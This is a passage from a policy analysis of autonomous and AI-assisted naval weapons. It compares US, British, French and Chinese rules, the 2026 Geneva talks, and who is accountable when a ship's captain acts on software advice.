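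Most ship self-defence is exempt from this review. A weapon is exempt if an operator supervises it, it fires only at materiel, and it defends a crewed platform against "attempted time-critical or saturation attacks". The exemption extends to networked defence, so it could cover one destroyer firing automatically to protect another. A similar exemption covers the defence of uncrewed vessels. Exempt weapons must still follow the rule on human judgement and undergo testing and legal review.

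Supervision means that the operator can end an engagement "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". The directive sets no minimum time for the operator to react. A Phalanx gun fires 50 rounds a second, so an operator who takes three seconds to notice a mistake and press a button stops it after about 150 rounds. That may be soon enough if the target is a flock of birds, but not if it is a helicopter.

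The directive also affects retraining. A previously approved weapon needs a new senior review if its algorithms, targets or surroundings "substantially differ" from those the officials approved, but the directive gives no threshold for a substantial difference. A self-defence weapon that was originally exempt from senior review stays exempt as long as its use does not change. If the Navy retrained such a weapon's model every week, testers would have to check each time that safety features still worked, but no senior official would have to review it. The directive even requires tests to confirm that engineers can rapidly reprogram a weapon's algorithms on new data.

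The directive covers software only if it is part of a weapon system. It counts target identification and prioritisation as functions of a semi-autonomous weapon, so a program like SYCOIEA would probably be covered if the US Navy connected it to a ship's missiles. A program that labels vessels for the bridge crew probably would not be, although a wrong label could delay a decision to fire. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that the Pentagon should treat the whole software-run kill chain as a weapon system. This would close the gap, but officials might then have to examine updates to dozens of programs that have no direct link to a weapon.

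### The revision ordered in 2026

President Trump's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), issued on 5 June, ordered the Pentagon to update the directive by 3 September and review it every year after that. It is unclear whether the Pentagon has issued the update, so the 2023 text remains the best public guide.

The memorandum directs agencies to eliminate "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", but it also requires AI that is reliable and controllable, and defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action. It neither repeats nor cancels the rule on appropriate human judgement. A week later Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth about the risks of a rapid revision and asked how the Pentagon would protect American and allied forces if the new version sped up fielding, compressed testing or limited the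 judgement of commanders and operators.

Noah Tan argued in Just Security that the definitions need an update but not an overhaul, because people routinely confuse semi-autonomous, operator-supervised and fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon's own statements illustrate this. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* carries a Bloomberg report on an unpublished targeting doctrine that the US military approved in April 2026. The doctrine describes future systems in which "AI initiates actions with human monitoring" and says that the speed of war may require "completely autonomous systems". An official told Bloomberg that the Pentagon's AI technologies "do not autonomously select or strike targets". But the Phalanx gun has selected and fired on targets by itself for decades in automatic mode. The official's statement is true only if fixed-logic weapons do not count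 as AI, and then it does not cover the automatic weapons already aboard ships.

Written requirements also do not always reach the engineers. On 14 October 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal agencies for Congress, published a survey of ten officials working on ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that four officials said their project's requirements did not match the Pentagon's principles for responsible AI, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system after deployment. The office that helps teach those principles had filled three of its ten posts. The sample is small and some projects were at an early stage, but a frequently retrained system depends on monitoring after deployment more than on any other safeguard.

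### The British, French and Chinese positions

Britain's defence AI policy of June 2022, *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*, rejects weapons that identify, select and attack targets without "context-appropriate human involvement". People can provide that involvement by supervising a weapon in real time or by setting its limits beforehand. The policy cites defending a ship against hypersonic missiles as a case where the system may have to fire faster than a person could react.

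JSP 936, the Ministry of Defence's November 2024 directive, turns this policy into duties for the people who develop and use AI. It covers safety, legal and ethical risks throughout a system's life, and makes a senior officer in each part of the ministry responsible for them. Because it is not limited to weapons, it would apply to SYCOIEA even if the program only gave advice. But neither British document sets a minimum time for an officer to check a recommendation.

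In April 2021, France's defence ethics committee, which advises the armed forces minister, rejected fully autonomous lethal weapons, meaning those that can change their own operating rules and engage targets outside the limits their commanders set. It accepted partially autonomous weapons under certain conditions. With these, commanders assess the situation and then assign tasks such as identification and engagement to the software within a defined framework. A weapon can fire without approval for each shot and still count as partially autonomous, provided its software cannot leave that framework.

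In a 2022 paper for the UN talks, China defined an unacceptable autonomous weapon as one that is lethal, carries out its whole task without human intervention, cannot be stopped once it starts, attacks regardless of conditions or targets, and learns by itself in ways that exceed human expectations. If a weapon must have all five features, which is the natural reading, the definition covers almost no weapon that a navy would want. Navies want missiles that distinguish enemy ships from friendly ones, and such missiles lack the fourth feature. A model that engineers retrain ashore would lack the fifth, because it does not learn by itself.

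There is little public evidence of how the Chinese navy views AI in command. In *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (2024), Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University reviewed dozens of Chinese-language articles by military and defence-industry experts. Many of the experts doubted that the armed forces had good enough data or that AI systems were trustworthy enough for combat. These published opinions concern the armed forces as a whole. They suggest that Chinese officers share some Western worries, but they do not show how much a Chinese captain may delegate to AI.

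### Three decisions under four policies

None of the four governments wrote its text for these particular decisions, so the table applies their general terms to each case.

| | Automatic fire at an incoming missile | Fire at an unidentified aircraft | Attack on a distant ship |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Allowed under supervision, without senior review | Silent on how certain the identification must be | No senior review if an operator selects the ship, but usually required if the weapon selects it |
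| Britain | Allowed, with control through settings if necessary | Requires human involvement, but silent on how much | Requires human involvement, but silent on approval of each target |
| France | Allowed within a framework set by commanders | Silent on how certain the identification must be | Allowed within the framework, rejected if the software can leave it |
| China | Allowed if someone can stop it | Silent on how certain the identification must be | Silent on whether a person must choose the ship |

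All four policies allow automatic fire at an incoming missile. They agree largely because crews have little time to respond and because, when governments wrote the policies, their navies already had guns that could fire automatically.

A mistake about the aircraft is the most likely to kill civilians, and the policies give the least guidance on this case. If an officer aboard an American ship selects the aircraft and orders the shot, the weapon is only semi-autonomous and the decision falls under the rules of engagement, which are mostly secret. If the ship fires automatically, the weapon is exempt from senior review only if it is intended for use against an attempted attack, but the crew does not know whether this aircraft is attacking. The directive also refers to a separate dictionary to define "materiel" and does not explain how the term applies to an aircraft with people aboard.

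The American directive is the most precise on the case of the distant ship. If an officer selects an enemy destroyer 500 km away, a subsonic missile needs about 27 minutes to reach it. At 25 knots, the destroyer can move 21 km in that time, so it could be anywhere in an area of almost 1,400 square kilometres, which may also contain merchant ships. If the missile receives a new position when it is 50 km away, the area shrinks to about 14 square kilometres. The directive treats a homing missile as semi-autonomous if tactics "maximize the probability" that only selected targets are in its view when its seeker switches on. An updated position clearly raises that probability. But the directive sets no minimum, so a navy that loses its link to the missile has to decide whether a search of 1,400 square kilometres still counts as semi-autonomous.

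### The talks in Geneva

Countries have not agreed on a definition of a lethal autonomous weapon (Congressional Research Service, 2026). Governments have discussed such weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty whose protocols restrict mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Any of the treaty's 128 member states can block a decision.

The treaty's Seventh Review Conference ended in Geneva early on 21 November 2026. Before it began, a group of government experts agreed on elements of a possible instrument but not on whether it would be legally binding, according to News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026). Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed formal negotiations on binding rules. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* reports that about 100 countries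 supported such rules, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the proposal. Some formal sessions were also cancelled because of Russia's procedural objections, according to diplomats quoted in a Greek report, InfoCom's *ΟΗΕ* (2026).

The conference gave the experts two more years to develop an instrument and recommend its legal status. News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) quotes the UN disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, who called this a "significant achievement" and said that a binding treaty was still possible. The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the lack of a mandate to negotiate one, noting that 163 states had backed a UN resolution in October calling for negotiations. The experts now have an instrument to write and a deadline, which is some progress, but the countries that opposed binding rules can still block them in 2028. Some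 observers quoted by InfoCom therefore want states to prepare for talks outside the existing treaty. Those talks would not need everyone's consent, but they might produce rules that the largest navies never accept.

The Red Cross wants to ban autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or directly target people, and to restrict the rest. Its proposal would probably allow a gun that fires only at missiles. The proposal is less clear about a system that fires automatically at crewed aircraft, because the software selects a machine as its target but the shot kills the pilot. Negotiators will have to settle this question for any agreement to have much effect on ships.

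### Arguments for wider delegation

The American Joint Staff argues in its 2026 targeting doctrine that fast-moving warfare and rivals' progress in AI may require full autonomy. The argument about speed is hard to rebut when a missile is seconds from impact. However, the doctrine governs how forces choose what to strike, where waiting usually means missing an opportunity rather than losing a crew.

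Robert Work emphasises attacks large enough to overwhelm human operators. If an officer takes 10 seconds over each contact and subsonic missiles arrive 90 seconds after they appear, the officer can deal with only nine, leaving 11 of a 20-missile raid without a decision. Directive 3000.09 counts a particular flight of aircraft as a specific target group, and by the same logic an officer could approve one response to a whole raid. The software would then choose weapons and timing for all 20 missiles, but a person would still have selected the targets. A friendly jet returning among the missiles could be approved as a target along with them, so the software would have to flag any contact whose speed or height did not fit the group.

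Fatigue is another reason to delegate. Babick describes destroyer crews who stand watch for six hours and rest for six, sometimes for weeks. Meals, maintenance and paperwork also have to fit between watches, so nobody on that schedule can sleep for six hours without a break. Software does not get tired, and at four in the morning it may well classify a contact better than the person on watch. But a tired officer also supervises poorly and will probably accept more recommendations without checking them. Fatigue is therefore a good reason to automate work that needs little supervision, but not to let software control weapons subject to an exhausted officer's veto. A navy could also reduce fatigue by putting more people aboard.

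### Arguments for tighter limits

The Red Cross's main argument is that people who cannot foresee what an autonomous weapon will hit, or limit its effects, will have difficulty complying with the rules that protect civilians. At sea, this problem mainly takes the form of identification errors. Work replies, citing the Vincennes, that overloaded people make such errors too. His point supports software that helps with identification more than it supports automatic fire.

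Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, would prohibit weapons that people cannot meaningfully control. This is the best answer to supervision in which an officer has a veto but no time to use it. However, the rule would also prohibit the automatic guns that protect crews today if it were applied literally to the last five seconds before impact. A defender of those guns could say that their short range, their narrow conditions of use and the captain's decision to switch them on give people meaningful control. That argument is reasonable for a gun with a range of a mile, but much weaker for a missile that can reach an airliner 100 km away, because the crew cannot survey everything that might enter such a large area.

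Paul Scharre, who led the Pentagon group that drafted the 2012 directive, compares the danger of escalation to a stock-market "flash crash", in which trading programs react to one another before anyone can intervene. Two rival ships shadowing each other in a crisis could escalate in a similar way if one ship's system fired at a drone and the other's treated the launch as an attack. Supporters of automatic defence can reply that destroying an incoming missile kills nobody, and that losing a destroyer and its 300 sailors would be far more likely to start a war. Both points are right, and together they suggest limiting automatic fire to objects about to hit the ship. This carries little risk of escalation, whereas firing back automatically at whoever launched them carries a great deal.

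Human Rights Watch (2023) called the Pentagon's current directive on autonomous weapons an inadequate response to concerns about accountability and other problems. The directive requires people who authorise or operate an autonomous weapon to use it with "appropriate care" and in accordance with the law of war. However, it does not specify who has breached that duty when an officer followed a recommendation that there was no time to check.

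### What a destroyer crew would need

Babick considers AI from the viewpoint of a destroyer's executive officer, the second-in-command, who is responsible for training across the ship. He argues that by 2027 such an officer should expect AI that is bounded, transparent and resilient. A bounded tool does a defined job and, for procedures, draws only on approved documents. A transparent tool shows the basis for a recommendation and the level of confidence in it. To be resilient, a tool must first run on the ship's own computers without a network, because an enemy may jam the link and transmitting can reveal the ship's position.

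Most of his examples are safe, such as finding patterns in maintenance records, summarising logs and helping sailors find instructions during a fire. He does not propose that AI fire weapons. The same tests give different results for the three decisions. A missile-defence program can easily be bounded and run locally, but the crew would have to study its reasoning beforehand because nobody has time to read an explanation during the engagement. Transparency is most valuable with an unidentified aircraft, because the officer may have a minute or two to question the evidence. An attack on a distant ship does worst on the third test, because the target's position usually comes from somewhere else.

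Before accepting a tool, Babick also wants an executive officer to ask which manual processes remain if it fails, whether the watch can work without it, and whether the crew still has the knowledge that the tool provides. He compares AI to satellite navigation, which eroded sailors' skill at navigating by the stars. A crew could test itself by switching off automatic track matching for one watch a week, but it would do worse on that watch and could not safely run the drill when an attack was likely.

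Commanders above the ship can encourage or discourage this kind of caution. Admiral Daryl Caudle, the head of the US Navy, issued his Fighting Instructions to the fleet in 2026, and the Navy's data strategy in July emphasized speed. Both documents rank below Directive 3000.09, which binds every military department, so neither can exempt a new weapon from senior review or the rule on human judgement. But they can affect how willing a captain is to delay an update or leave an automatic mode off.

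### A captain's responsibility for unchecked advice

US Navy Regulations make a commanding officer's responsibility for the ship "absolute", so the Navy can remove a captain for a mistake by a subordinate or a computer program without proving that the captain committed a crime. Criminal guilt requires much more than being in command. An officer who shoots down an airliner after honestly and reasonably mistaking it for an attacker has generally not committed a war crime.

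The law of war also holds commanders criminally responsible if they knew or should have known of their subordinates' crimes and failed to act. This doctrine is hard to apply to software, because a program has no intentions and so cannot commit a crime. Lawyers have to ask instead whether the captain's own decisions were careless. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires "all reasonable precautions" in operations at sea to avoid civilian losses. Britain, France and China have joined the protocol. The United States has not, but it accepts a duty to take precautions.

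Whether an officer acted reasonably depends on what the officer knew and how much time there was. Suppose software recommends firing at a contact, the captain has 20 seconds, and confirming the contact's identity with the carrier takes 30. Nobody can fairly blame the captain for skipping that check. But the shortage of time was foreseeable, so an investigator can ask whether the captain used the hours before the watch to check that the identification equipment worked and to find out when friendly aircraft would return and which mistakes the software was known to make.

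Who is at fault may depend on who knew about the problem. If the captain read a warning that the software mistook returning jets for missiles but left the setting unchanged, much of the fault is the captain's. If engineers ashore knew and did not tell the ship, most of it is theirs. Kevin Eyer alleges that something similar happened to the crew of the Gettysburg. Directive 3000.09 supports this division in principle, because it makes the military departments responsible for testing, for understandable displays and for training operators in a system's limits. If nobody knew of the fault and the tests were sound, there may be no individual to punish. The government can still compensate the victims' families, as the United States did after it shot down Flight 655.

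This division is fair only if the captain had a real choice beforehand. A captain who had no say in the settings, could not refuse an update and never saw the test results had little control over the outcome and should carry less of the blame. If the Navy takes those decisions away from the ship, it cannot reasonably keep treating the captain's responsibility as absolute.

Accountability also affects how officers treat a program's advice. The captain of the Stark lost his career after failing to defend his ship, and investigators condemned the captain of the Gettysburg for firing. Once software records a recommendation for every contact, following it becomes easier to defend than overruling it. An officer who follows bad advice can say that the Navy supplied and approved the program, but one who overrules correct advice and loses the ship will face an inquiry that has the advice on record.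 This gives even a well-trained officer a personal reason to accept recommendations without much checking.

The Navy could reduce that pressure by logging the evidence on the screen, the known faults and the seconds available along with the recommendation, so that an investigator can judge whether a careful officer would have done the same. Commanders could also promise not to punish officers for rejecting the software's advice if they had a sensible reason at the time. They would have to keep that promise even when the software turned out to be right.
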